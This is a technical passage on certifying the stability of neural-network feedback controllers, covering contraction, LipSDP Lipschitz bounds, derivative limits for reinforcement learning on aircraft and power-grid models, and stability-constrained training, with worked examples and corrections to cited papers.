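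This works so well because the loop has one state and one neuron. In larger loops, the split removes the instability, but the test still treats the remainder as an arbitrary function with bounded gain.

### Trajectories that converge to each other

The calculation above measured r relative to zero. A Lipschitz constant compares any two inputs, so it can also prove a stronger property. A loop is incrementally stable, or contracting, if any two of its trajectories converge to each other. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, define this by the inequality

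|x(k) − x′(k)| ≤ Cρᵏ|x(0) − x′(0)|

for any two trajectories x and x′ with the same external inputs, where C is a constant and ρ is below 1.

The proof uses an incremental quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality on the differences between two runs of the same component. If δv is the difference between a neuron's two inputs and δw the difference between its two outputs, a neuron with slopes in [α, 1] satisfies

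(δw − αδv)(δv − δw) ≥ 0

The Lyapunov function becomes V = δxᵀPδx, the squared distance between the two states, weighted by P. The biases cancel in the differences, so the analyst does not need to know the neurons' equilibrium values.

For the one-state loop, this leads to the same 2-by-2 matrix as in the first section, with the slope bound in place of the sector. A multiplier again exists if α is above 2/7. But the slope of tanh falls to 2/7 at |x| of about 1.24, while the ratio tanh(x)/x falls to 2/7 at about 3.49, so the certified region is about a third as wide as with the sector. Trajectories outside this smaller region can indeed move apart. The distance between two that start at 2 and 2.1 grows from 0.1 to 0.116 after one step, although both eventually reach zero. A different measure of distance can sometimes certify a larger region. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using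 Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains the controller and the measure of distance together.

The certificate covers a smaller region, but it also covers disturbances. With an unknown input d(k) added to the loop, the distance between two trajectories with the same disturbance shrinks by at least 9% per step while both states are between −1 and 1, where the slope of tanh is at least 0.42. If |d(k)| never exceeds 0.33, no trajectory that starts in this interval leaves it. This limit cannot be much larger, because a constant disturbance above 0.344 drives the state from zero to infinity.

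A constant disturbance d = 0.3 moves the equilibrium to about 0.78. The sector certificate was for an equilibrium at zero, so the analyst would have to find the new equilibrium and calculate new sectors around it. The contraction certificate holds without any change. It also guarantees that if the estimate of d is off by 0.01, the predicted state is off by at most about 0.11, provided the prediction starts from the true state.

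Contraction alone does not always mean that the loop comes to rest. Wang and colleagues give the example

x(k+1) = (0.5 + β(k))x(k) + b

where β(k) alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. All trajectories converge to each other, but for b = 1 they end up alternating between 2.76 and 2.93. If no component changes over time, this cannot happen. A trajectory delayed by one step is then also a trajectory, so successive states come closer and closer together and the state converges.

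### Computing incremental constraints for a whole network

In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020), Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab combine the constraints on individual neurons into one constraint on the whole network. They start with a box of network inputs and pass bounds from layer to layer, as in the pendulum certificate, but enclose each activation function between two straight lines. The bounds determine each neuron's smallest and largest possible slopes.

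An LMI then checks whether the neurons' constraints, each with its own multiplier, imply the desired inequality for the network, such as a Lipschitz bound or the decrease of a Lyapunov function. A ReLU neuron is exactly linear if its input keeps the same sign throughout the box. Its constraint is then an equality, so its multiplier may also be negative. A smaller box fixes the input sign of more neurons and makes the description more accurate.

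Their loop example is a double integrator, a plant whose input acts as an acceleration, with an extra growth factor:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

Here A is 1.2 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B has the entries 1 and 0.5. Both eigenvalues of A are 1.2, so a pure small-gain test would fail. The controller is a ReLU network with two layers of 32 neurons, trained on 6,284 samples of a model predictive controller. Hashemi and colleagues search for the largest box |x₁| ≤ ε, |x₂| ≤ ε on which the LMI has a solution, and find ε = 0.669, whereas the predictive controller's limit on each state is 5. They then fit the largest ellipse xᵀPx ≤ β into this box.

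This certificate proves less than contraction because it compares each trajectory only with the equilibrium. It also requires only that V does not increase, so it proves that no trajectory leaves the ellipse. Proving convergence would require V to strictly decrease.

### Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so analysts calculate upper bounds. The simplest is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the most it can lengthen a vector, as a factor. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this the trivial bound. It is valid for activation functions with slopes in [0, 1], because these never increase the distance between two inputs. It is often much too large, because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches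 most.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a tighter method, LipSDP. For a network with one layer of activation functions, v = W¹x + b¹, w = φ(v) and f = W²w + b², it looks for the smallest L and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

|W²δw|² − L²|δx|² + Σ λᵢδwᵢ(δvᵢ − δwᵢ) ≤ 0

for all δx and δw. The slope bounds make the sum nonnegative for the real network, so |W²δw|, the change in the output, is at most L|δx|. The condition is an LMI in L² and the multipliers.

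A network with two neurons shows the difference between the methods:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Setting L = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 2 in LipSDP makes the left-hand side −(δx − δw₁ − δw₂)², which is never positive. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, and its steepest slope is about 0.93.

The bound can fall further if the inputs stay in a limited region. For an image classifier with 784 inputs and 200 neurons in its inner layers, Hashemi and colleagues obtain a global bound of 14.38 and a local bound of 6.75. The local bound raises the change per pixel that the classifier provably tolerates for the tested image from 0.028 to 0.059.

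### An error in the original multipliers

The original version of LipSDP also had multipliers for pairs of neurons, which were meant to give the most accurate bounds. For neurons 1 and 2, they add the term

λ₁₂(δw₁ − δw₂)((δv₁ − δv₂) − (δw₁ − δw₂))

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that this term can be negative, which invalidates the proof. Suppose both neurons are ReLUs. The input of neuron 1 rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The input of neuron 2 rises from 0 to 1, so its output rises by 1. Then δv₁ − δv₂ is 0.5 and δw₁ − δw₂ is −1, so the term is −1.5λ₁₂. Pauli and colleagues' formula contains an extra factor of 2 and should give −3 for λ₁₂ = 1. They print −2, but this doesn't affect their conclusion because both values are negative.

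The two-neuron network above is their second counterexample, apart from a change of signs that leaves f the same. It approximates the cosine to within 0.085 between −π/2 and π/2. Both neurons have the same δv, so the extra term is −λ₁₂(δw₁ − δw₂)². With λ₁₂ = 1 and the other multipliers at zero, this term cancels |W²δw|², and the condition holds for any L, however small. This would mean that f is constant, but f falls from 1.02 at x = 0 to about −0.03 at x = π/2.

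The term is invalid because the slope bound applies only to two points on the same curve, such as the operating points of two identical neurons during one run. The term compares the change in one neuron with the change in another, which involves four points, and the slope bound does not limit that difference. The coupling between the two neurons in the first section is still valid because it compares points within a single run. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) uses the coupling in this form.

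Pauli and colleagues restrict LipSDP to one multiplier per neuron, as do Wang and colleagues (2026). Current work mainly tries to make LipSDP faster, since the LMI still grows with the network. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer in turn. ECLipsE-Fast replaces these programs with a formula, which is faster but usually gives a looser bound. For the two-neuron network, it gives √2, between LipSDP's 1 and the product bound of 2. EP-LipSDP rewrites the whole problem so that simpler algorithms can solve it with less memory and without loosening the bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such methods generally still scale much worse than the product of norms.

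### Keeping more than one number

Wang and colleagues look for a middle way between the small-gain test and the full semidefinite program. The small-gain test describes the network by |δw|² ≤ L²|δξ|², where ξ contains the plant state and the other signals that may enter the network. They replace this with the more general inequality

δξᵀY₁δξ + 2δξᵀY₃δw + δwᵀY₂δw ≤ 0

and let the program adapt the matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ to the plant. The middle term can express the sign of the controller's response, which the small-gain test ignores. A fast Lipschitz method handles all layers except the last, so the size of the remaining LMIs depends only on the plant and the widths of the last two layers.

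In one of their tests, a spacecraft docks with another. A constant push would make the uncontrolled spacecraft drift away without limit, so the plant by itself has no finite gain. Wang and colleagues include a conventional linear controller in the plant, and a tanh network with layers of 256, 256 and 2 neurons adds a correction. The thrusters may deviate from their commands by 5%. The table gives each method's best bound on the incremental L2 gain from disturbances to the state. The last two columns are for an artificial five-state plant and networks with 50 neurons per layer.

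| Method | Docking | 60 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full semidefinite program | 1.15 | 7.68 | out of memory |
| Reduced condition | 1.23 | 7.75 | 7.72 |
| Small gain | 1.79 | 9.20 | 10.29 |

The full program ran out of memory at 80 layers on a laptop with 16 GB. For docking, the reduced condition removes almost 90% of the gap between the small-gain bound and the full program's bound. The search under the reduced condition may miss a certificate that exists, so its failure does not show that the full program would also fail.

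### Training policies with a Lipschitz bound

An engineer can also fix the Lipschitz bound before training, by building the network from layers that respect it. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained such networks to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum. With a bound of 4, the average return was −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained network. When the measurements arrived 0.1 seconds late, the bounded network could still hold the pendulum upright, but the unconstrained one could not. The same happened when an attacker altered the measurements by a small amount (0.11 in norm). A bound of 3 harmed performance, which Barbara and colleagues attribute to the sharp changes in torque that the best swing-up policy needs.

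They also trained networks to play the video game Pong from images, where a perfect score is 21. The measured gain in the table is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a search found, so the true Lipschitz constant lies between this value and the certified bound. The last column gives the average size of the smallest targeted image change that makes the network lose.

| Type of layer | Certified bound | Measured gain | Score | Attack size |
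|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |

Spectral normalization enforces the product bound by dividing each weight matrix by its norm. With the bound set to 10, the search found a gain of only 2.78, and the network lost almost every point. A loose bound therefore reduces performance when it is enforced during training, in addition to making the analysis less accurate. Cayley layers use matrices that preserve length. Sandwich layers rely on the same kind of constraint as LipSDP, so individual layers may have norms above 1 as long as the whole network respects the bound.

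None of these results is a stability certificate. An upright pendulum is unstable without control, so a Lipschitz bound on the whole controller is not enough to prove that the pendulum stays upright. *React to Surprises* obtains a certificate by adding a learned part to a conventional controller that already stabilizes the plant, so the gain bound from the small-gain theorem applies only to the learned part.

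The test plant is a linearized cart with a pole whose mass is uncertain, between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. The learned part of the controller receives either the raw measurements or, in a second design, the difference between each measurement and the prediction of a model that runs alongside the plant. If the model were exact, the learned part could not influence this difference, because the model receives the same control input as the plant. With an uncertain mass it has some influence, but much less than on the measurements, so the small-gain theorem allows it a larger gain. The Lipschitz bounds were 1.7 with the prediction differences and 0.15 with the raw measurements. The filters in front of the two networks also differ in scale by a factor of 20, so the design that uses prediction differences could react about 230 times as strongly.

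With the prediction differences, the policy stabilized the loop over the whole range of masses, and its cost was close to that of the best fixed-gain controller for a known mass. With the raw measurements and the bound of 0.15, the policy also stabilized the loop, but its cost was far higher. An unconstrained recurrent network given the raw measurements performed well for most masses but became unstable for light poles. The instability appeared only in simulations much longer than the training episodes.

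## Reinforcement learning for an aircraft formation and a power grid

Jin and Lavaei replace the single Lipschitz constant of a policy with a lower and an upper limit on each of its partial derivatives. These limits also show whether an output rises or falls with an input, and which inputs it ignores. One certificate covers all policies within the limits, so a reinforcement learning program can change the weights while the policy is running without requiring a new certificate, as long as the derivatives stay within the limits.

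Jin and Lavaei argue that the Colorado group's method, which computes new boxes of allowed weights during learning, quickly becomes intractable as networks grow. Their own program has one multiplier for each pair of policy input and output, regardless of how many neurons lie between them. It also does not need the controller's exact parameters, as they note in a companion conference paper, *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Smoothness for Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

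### Splitting each output into one term per input

The plant now runs in continuous time, ẋ = Ax + Bu + g(x), where g contains the nonlinear part. The control input is u = π(x) + e, where e is the exploration noise that the learning program adds to try out different actions. For each output i and input j, the analyst chooses limits such that

αᵢⱼ ≤ ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ ≤ βᵢⱼ

Take a policy with one output and two inputs, and suppose that π(0, 0) = 0. Moving from the state to the origin one coordinate at a time gives

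π(x₁, x₂) = [π(x₁, x₂) − π(0, x₂)] + [π(0, x₂) − π(0, 0)]

Call the two brackets q₁ and q₂. Only x₁ changes in the first bracket, so by the mean value theorem q₁ is x₁ times the derivative at some point in between. It therefore lies between α₁x₁ and β₁x₁. The same holds for q₂ and x₂, so for each input

(qⱼ − αⱼxⱼ)(βⱼxⱼ − qⱼ) ≥ 0

This is the sector inequality from the first section, but it now describes the whole policy's response to one input. The lower limit may be negative.

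Jin and Lavaei illustrate the gain in information with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = (tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁, sin x₂)

where a is unknown but at most 0.1 in magnitude. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and a bound of 1 on the gain allows either output to respond to either input in either direction. The separate limits are [−0.1, 0.6] for the first output and x₁, [−1, 1] for the second output and x₂, and zero for the other two pairs.

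The paper's printed formula for this constraint has the wrong sign in its cross terms, although the matrix in the proof is correct. This error turns the interval [α, β] into [−β, −α]. Symmetric limits are unaffected, but if the computations used the printed formula, the results below for one-sided limits apply to policies that respond in the opposite direction.

### The semidefinite program and the exploration noise

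For a linear plant and V = xᵀPx, the program looks for a positive semidefinite P and multipliers λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 such that

dV/dt + Σ λᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼxⱼ)(βᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) + |x|²/γ − γ|e|² < 0

for all x, q and e that are not all zero. Here dV/dt is 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu), and each entry of u is the sum of its terms qᵢⱼ plus the noise eᵢ. For a fixed γ this is an LMI in P and the multipliers. Jin and Lavaei start with a small γ, raise it until the solver finds a solution, and then repeat the search with other limits on the derivatives.

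The sum is never negative for a policy within the limits. Dropping it and integrating from time 0 to T gives

∫|x|² dt ≤ γ² ∫|e|² dt + γV(x(0))

so γ bounds the L2 gain from the exploration noise to the state. The paper prints this inequality without its last term, which is correct only if the loop starts at the equilibrium.

The plant ẋ = −x + u shows why the sign of a policy's slope matters as well as its size. The plant's L2 gain is 1, so the small-gain theorem allows only policies with a Lipschitz constant below 1. This excludes steep negative slopes, although they do no harm in this loop because they push the state towards zero. Suppose instead that the derivative of the policy lies between −10 and 0.5, and take V = x² with a multiplier of 0.2. Without the two γ terms, the matrix of the condition has rows (−1, 0.05) and (0.05, −0.2), so it is negative definite. With them, the condition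 holds for γ = 2.03. This is close to the best possible value, because the allowed policy π(x) = 0.5x gives a gain of exactly 2.

For a nonlinear plant, an IQC with its own filter describes g, as in the certificate for the car. The filter has as many states as the plant. The aircraft formation has 15 states, so P is a 30-by-30 matrix with 465 unknowns.

### A converse for a larger class of controllers

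After the split, each qᵢⱼ can be any function of the full state that stays in its sector, and the terms no longer have to come from one policy. Jin and Lavaei call the loop with such functions a surrogate system. If the surrogate is stable for all such functions, the original loop is stable for every policy within the limits. They note that the split may make the analysis conservative.

They also prove a converse for linear plants. They enlarge the surrogate class again, letting qᵢⱼ depend on the whole signal xⱼ over time, with limits on its energy instead of limits at each moment. If the loop is stable for every controller in this class, the semidefinite program has a solution.

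The S-procedure could fail with two or more constraints in the first section, but it works here because these constraints apply to whole signals. Suppose we take two signals that the plant can produce, delay one until they hardly overlap, and add them with suitable weights. The value of each constraint is then nearly the weighted average of its values for the two original signals. The constraint values that the plant can produce therefore form a convex set, apart from its boundary. If the loop is stable for the whole class, this set lies a positive distance from the region where all constraints hold. A plane then separates the two, and its coefficients are the multipliers.

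A mass on a damped spring shows how much the larger class can cost. Let

ẍ = −x − 0.2ẋ + u

and let the policy read only the position x, with a derivative between −k and 0, so that it acts like a second spring.

| Controllers | The loop is stable for |
|---|---|
| One fixed policy | every k |
| Policies whose weights may change at any time | k up to about 0.73 |
| Surrogate class with memory, and the semidefinite program | k up to 0.44 |

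With a fixed policy, the total energy, including the energy stored in the second spring, falls whenever the mass moves. If the weights change during the motion, the energy can grow. For k = 3, suppose the policy is u = 0 while the mass moves outwards and u = −3x while it returns. The speed at the centre then grows by 59% with every half swing. A certificate that permits any change of weights has to exclude limits that allow this growth, even though each of the two policies is stable on its own.

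The split causes no loss here if the weights may change arbitrarily fast, because a linear policy with time-varying coefficients can reproduce any behaviour of the memoryless surrogate. It loses information only about policies that change slowly or stay fixed. The remaining gap, from 0.44 to 0.73, comes from controllers with memory. A controller that reacts to the position with a slight lag works against the damping, and a feedforward network cannot do this.

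Methods that certify a single policy with particular weights avoid the drawbacks of covering all the others. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) starts from the policy's value function, which estimates the future reward or penalty from each state, and trains a network to correct it until the corrected function proves stability. Kamal and colleagues impose a stability condition on the actual weights during training.

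### Four aircraft in formation

In the first experiment, four aircraft have to keep a given distance from each other. For each aircraft, with horizontal position z and roll angle θ, the model is

z̈ = v and θ̈ = 10(sin θ + v)

where v consists of an existing feedback law for speed and roll plus the policy's output u. The state contains three distance errors and the speed, roll angle and roll rate of each aircraft. The existing law does not correct the distances, so Jin and Lavaei add a linear controller that does. The learned policy improves on this nominal controller.

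Each aircraft measures only the distances to its immediate neighbours, so only six of the 60 partial derivatives of the four outputs with respect to the 15 states can be nonzero. The table gives the largest Lipschitz constant l that the program could certify in this experiment and the second one.

| Description of the policy | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gain bound | 0.8 | 0.4 |
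| Separate limits, zero for unused inputs | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| The same with one-sided limits | 2.5 | 1.1 |

To set the one-sided limits, Jin and Lavaei monitor the derivatives during learning. If a derivative has been positive over the latest iterations, they set its limits to −0.1l and l instead of −l and l.

The step from the first row to the second is larger than it looks, because l limits the response of all outputs together in the first row but limits each derivative separately in the second. With the neighbour pattern of the four aircraft, a limit of 1.2 on each derivative allows policies with an overall Lipschitz constant of up to 2.2.

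The learning program uses trust region policy optimization, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Jin and Lavaei add two penalties for abrupt behaviour, one on the difference between successive control inputs and one on the policy's gradient. Without the penalties, a linear policy and a network with one layer of five neurons hardly learned. In a test run, the learned policy, a five-layer network, had a cost of 41.0, 30% below the nominal controller's 58.3. The Lipschitz constants stayed within 1.2 throughout learning, so the second row of the table covers these policies.

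The certificate contains a doubtful step. The paper splits the sine term into a linear part and a remainder, which it prints as sin θ − θ, but the model gives 10(sin θ − θ). For roll angles up to π/2, the paper uses only the fact that the slope of sin θ − θ lies between −1 and 0. If the slope were −1 everywhere, the sine would have no effect. The model would then be z̈ = v and θ̈ = 10v, and θ̇ − 10ż would stay constant whatever the controller did. With the correct factor, the slope bound allows this case, so no policy could pass the test. The printed term is ten times smaller and does not cause this problem, so the published constants probably come from it and would need to be recomputed. Adding a sector bound would exclude the case where the sine has no effect, since sin θ is at least 0.64θ for positive angles up to π/2.

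### The New England power grid

The second experiment uses a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses, the nodes at which generators, loads and lines meet. Each generator has an angle θ and a frequency deviation θ̇, and obeys

mθ̈ + dθ̇ = pₘ − pₑ

where m is its inertia, d its damping, pₘ the mechanical power that drives it and pₑ the electrical power that it delivers. The electrical power depends on the sines of the angle differences between generators. Jin and Lavaei leave out the much smaller cosine terms. Each generator's network adjusts pₘ, using its own angle and frequency and those of the generators with which it can communicate. A common shift of all angles does not change any power flow, so here too a nominal controller has to stabilize the plant first.

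For an angle difference Δ of up to π/3, the slope of Δ − sin Δ lies between 0 and 0.5. Zames–Falb multipliers, introduced in the section on the car, turn this slope bound into an IQC. The last column of the table above lists the certified constants. The increase from 0.4 to 0.6 is 50%, although the paper describes it as a doubling. In a typical test, the learned policy had a cost of 23.9, which is 53% lower than the nominal controller's 50.8. As with the aircraft, the certificate covers stability and does not bound the cost.

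### Keeping a learning policy within its limits

Jin and Lavaei use hard thresholding to enforce a limit l° on the policy's Lipschitz constant l during training. If l exceeds l°, the learning program multiplies the weight matrix of each of the n layers by (l°/l)^(1/n). With three layers, l = 8 and l° = 1, every matrix is halved. If l is the product of the matrix norms, the new product is exactly l°. A figure caption in the paper describes another version that shrinks only the last layer, which scales the output and all its derivatives by the same factor.

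Neither version controls whether the policy's output rises or falls as an input increases. Suppose a policy with one input has derivatives between −0.3 and 1. It satisfies a Lipschitz limit of 1 but violates the lower of the one-sided limits −0.1 and 1. Dividing the last layer's weights by three would bring it within those limits, but would also reduce its largest derivative to 0.33.

Jin and Lavaei compared long training runs on the grid with hard thresholding, with an adaptive penalty on the gradient, and with neither. The policy without limits was slightly better at first, but after about iteration 500 it began to deteriorate. It eventually lost all its earlier gains and started to destabilize the grid. Its Lipschitz constant kept growing. With either kind of limit, the policy improved substantially and learning was more stable. Jin and Lavaei suggest noisy gradient estimates and sensitivity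 to the step size as possible causes of the collapse. The comparison is good evidence that limiting the gain helps learning, but any limit that stopped the growth might have worked as well as the certified one.

A limit that is too strict can make a policy perform poorly. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2020) enforces the plain small-gain condition on a model aircraft whose L2 gain is 30.8. The policy's Lipschitz constant must then be below 0.032, so the paper limits each of the network's three weight matrices to a norm of 0.31, which gives a product of 0.030. Ordinary training on the same task produced norms with a product of 217. The restricted policy performed poorly. The aircraft formation might allow larger gains partly because its nominal controller already provides much of the control, but separate limits on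 the derivatives also help, as the table shows.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorems require a plant that is stable without the learned policy. Jin and Lavaei reply that many physical systems already have a stabilizing controller, and that an engineer can otherwise design one first. In both experiments, as in the small-gain test, the requirement is unavoidable because every range of allowed derivatives contains zero. If the ranges exclude zero, the same proof can work for an unstable plant. For example, for ẋ = 0.5x + u and a policy derivative between −2 and −1, V = x² and a multiplier of 1 give the matrix with rows (−1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1), which is negative definite.

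The split also assumes that the policy outputs zero at the equilibrium. A network with biases can lose this property during learning. The nonzero output then acts like a constant part of e, whose energy is unbounded. Subtracting π(0) from the output after each update fixes this.

#### One-sided derivatives

The one-sided limits in the last row of the table must hold for every input that can occur, but Jin and Lavaei observed the derivatives only during learning. This does not matter for the aircraft, whose policies satisfied the symmetric limits. On the grid, the derivatives stayed within [−0.1, 1] or [−1, 0.1]. If any of them exceeded 0.6 in magnitude, the guarantee depends on the observed signs. New limits also require a new P. If a derivative changes sign during learning, the old and new certificates therefore do not cover the transition between them, a gap that Kretchmar warned about.

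The limits are easy to prove for a small network. In a network with one layer of tanh neurons, each neuron contributes to the derivative the product of its input weight, its output weight and the slope of tanh, which lies between 0 and 1. If five neurons have weight products of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.05 and −0.02, the derivative lies between −0.07 and 1.2 for every input. *Neural Exponential Stabilization of Control-affine Nonlinear Systems* (2024) computes such bounds for networks with several layers by multiplying intervals from layer to layer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a more general method, in which the verifier α,β-CROWN uses the chain rule to express the derivative as a separate computation and then bounds it the same way as the network's output. The analyst has to recompute the bounds whenever the weights change, but does not have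 to solve the semidefinite program again.

#### Angles and noise

The slope bounds for the sine hold only up to 90 degrees of roll for the aircraft and 60 degrees of angle difference for the grid. A finite L2 gain does not keep the angles within these ranges, for the same reason that it could not keep Zenati and Aouf's robot arm within its band. Jin and Lavaei say that the grid's range is large and includes both normal and abnormal operation, which makes a violation less likely but does not rule it out.

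The proof can supply the missing step. If E is the energy of the exploration noise, integrating the condition also gives

V(x(T)) ≤ V(x(0)) + γE

for every T, provided that the IQC for the sine is hard. If the ellipsoid V ≤ V(x(0)) + γE lies within the angle limits, the state cannot leave them, by the same induction as for the pendulum. In the example ẋ = −x + u, suppose that the derivative limits hold only for |x| ≤ 1 and that the loop starts at zero. An exploration energy of up to 0.49 is then safe. *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (2025) gives a direct LMI test for the energy-to-peak gain, which limits the largest momentary output for a given input energy.

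The noise must also have finite energy, and Jin and Lavaei let its standard deviation shrink during learning. A standard deviation proportional to 1/t gives finite expected energy from t = 1 onwards, but one proportional to 1/√t does not. If the noise never fades, the theorem still bounds the ratio of the energies but no longer shows that the state settles.

### Controllers that are monotone by construction

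*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) uses the same 39-bus grid but does not rely on observed signs. Each controller reads only the frequency deviation ω at its own bus and reduces the power supplied there by u(ω). The network adds up ReLU functions that switch on one after another as ω grows, with weights constrained so that the total slope is never negative. A mirrored set handles negative ω. The output therefore never decreases as ω increases, whatever weights training produces.

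The stability proof uses an energy function in place of a quadratic V. It adds the kinetic energy of the generators, the potential energy of the lines and a small cross term. Apart from the cross term, the controller changes this function at the rate

−(ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*))

where ω* is the deviation at equilibrium. The rate is never positive if u is monotone, however steep it is. The method therefore needs no Lipschitz limit, and the condition on the controller does not depend on the grid's parameters. It would not extend directly to the policies of Jin and Lavaei, which also respond to angles and to other generators. The proof is also for continuous time. A very steep controller that updates at intervals could overcorrect at every step.

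Cui and colleagues state that the region of attraction includes all states in which the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees. Their proof shows that the energy function V decreases inside this set, but not that trajectories stay there. The set does not limit the frequencies, and the controllers have limited power, so a generator that starts with a large enough frequency deviation will exceed the 90-degree limit. A set of the form V ≤ c within the angle limits would be a valid but smaller certified region.

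In the power grid experiment, training used two-second trajectories that started within 0.05 rad and 0.1 Hz of the equilibrium. An unconstrained network's training loss converged, but the network caused large oscillations in operation. The monotone network remained stable, and its average loss was 11% below that of an optimized linear controller. These simulations used a sixth-order generator model, while the proof uses a simpler model with only an angle and a frequency for each generator. The evidence of stability for the sixth-order model therefore comes from simulation.

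## Training a policy so that its certificate survives

The monotone frequency controllers need no check after training, because their stability argument holds for any weights that training produces. Few plants allow such a simple rule. An engineer who trains an ordinary network for reward and then runs the semidefinite program may find no certificate, or only a tiny certified region. Sometimes this happens because the loop is unstable, and sometimes because the program cannot certify the weights of a stable loop. For example, the two-neuron controller in the first section had the same control law as its one-neuron version but was harder to certify. Both earn the same reward, so training for reward alone does not favor the version that is easier to certify.

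The certificate therefore has to influence training. Jin and Lavaei do this with derivative limits fixed in advance. The methods below let the certificate change along with the weights, which makes the optimization harder.

### Why unknown weights spoil convexity

For fixed weights, the decrease condition is linear in the Lyapunov matrix P and the multipliers. If the weights are unknown too, the condition contains products of weights and P, and the set of stabilizing weights is not convex. Take the loop

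x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + b tanh(ax(k))

The weights a = 1 and b = −0.7 stabilize the loop near zero. So do a = −1 and b = 0.7, which give the same controller because tanh is odd. Halfway between these two pairs, both weights are zero and the loop is unstable.

Linear controllers have the same problem. For the two-state plant x(k+1) = u(k) with u = Kx, let K₁ have the rows (0, 4) and (0, 0), and let K₂ have the rows (0, 0) and (4, 0). Each controller brings every state to zero within two steps. Their average has the rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), and under it a state that starts at (1, 1) doubles at every step.

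A change of variables removes the difficulty for linear controllers. Let Q = P⁻¹ and L = KQ. Then V(x) = xᵀPx decreases at every step exactly when the matrix with block rows

(Q, (AQ + BL)ᵀ) and (AQ + BL, Q)

is positive definite. This is linear in Q and L, so the pairs (Q, L) form a convex set, and K = LQ⁻¹ recovers the controller. In the example, diagonal matrices Q with entries (20, 1) for K₁ and (1, 20) for K₂ satisfy the condition. The average of the two pairs (Q, L) gives a controller with rows (0, 0.19) and (0.19, 0), which shrinks every state to about a fifth of its size.

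### Imitating an expert while enlarging the certified region

Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, extend this change of variables to neural networks. For a neuron in the sector [α, β], they write

w = ½(α + β)v + ½(β − α)z

where z lies in the sector [−1, 1], so that the constraint becomes z² ≤ v². The first term is linear and joins the linear part of the loop. A matrix Ñ then produces u and v from x and z. Let D be the block diagonal matrix of P and the multipliers. The decrease condition is

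MᵀDM − D < 0

where M has the block rows (A + BÑ₁₁, BÑ₁₂) and (Ñ₂₁, Ñ₂₂). This has the same form as the linear problem, with the neurons in the role of extra states. Setting Q = D⁻¹ and L = ÑQ makes it linear again. Earlier methods obtained a convex condition by setting α to zero. For a feedforward controller, that rules out every unstable plant, for the same reason that the global sector failed in the one-neuron loop.

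One nonconvex condition remains. The entries of Ñ must come from an actual layered network, and the sector slopes depend on that network's weights, which determine the neurons' input intervals over the box of allowed states. Yin and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to imitate the expert and to reduce the mismatch between ÑQ and L. A semidefinite program then finds new matrices Q and L that satisfy the stability condition. After each round, a penalty term accumulates the remaining mismatch. The program also enlarges the ellipsoid by maximizing log det P⁻¹. This problem is convex with P⁻¹ as the unknown, although it was not with P.

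In the paper's car example, the expert is a model predictive controller, and the network has two layers of ten tanh neurons. Raising the weight on the size of the ellipsoid from 100 to 500 increased det P⁻¹ from 543 to 663. The ellipsoid's volume grew by 10%, or about 2.5% in each direction, but the network imitated the expert less closely. A simulation of 500 steps took about 0.01 seconds with either network and 0.38 seconds with the expert. The paper doesn't compare the networks with an unconstrained network or give training times.

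The certificates need one more check, because the semidefinite program certifies LQ⁻¹, but the network in the loop has the matrix Ñ, and training stopped while the two still differed. The norm of the difference was 0.14 and 0.08 for the two car controllers and 0.17 for a pendulum. If the pendulum's entire difference were in the gain from angle to torque, the torque would be wrong by 0.17 Nm per radian, nearly a quarter of the 0.735 Nm per radian due to gravity. An engineer can do this check by fixing the trained weights and solving the program of Theorem 1 once more, but the paper reports no such final run.

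In a test on a linear aircraft model, both networks had larger certified ellipses than their expert, a linear controller. Each ellipse is a set of starting states from which the aircraft provably stays within the allowed angles and pitch rates. Yin and colleagues take the larger ellipses as a sign that imitation can improve on the expert's robustness. The improvement is not in convergence, however, because the expert and the model are both linear and the state already converges from everywhere under the expert.

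### Projecting a recurrent controller after each learning step

Many controllers cannot measure the whole state. In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues balance a pendulum using only its angle. Their recurrent network has an internal state ξ, which can store information from earlier readings:

ξ(k+1) = A₁ξ(k) + B₁w(k) + B₂y(k)

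u(k) = C₁ξ(k) + D₁w(k) + D₂y(k)

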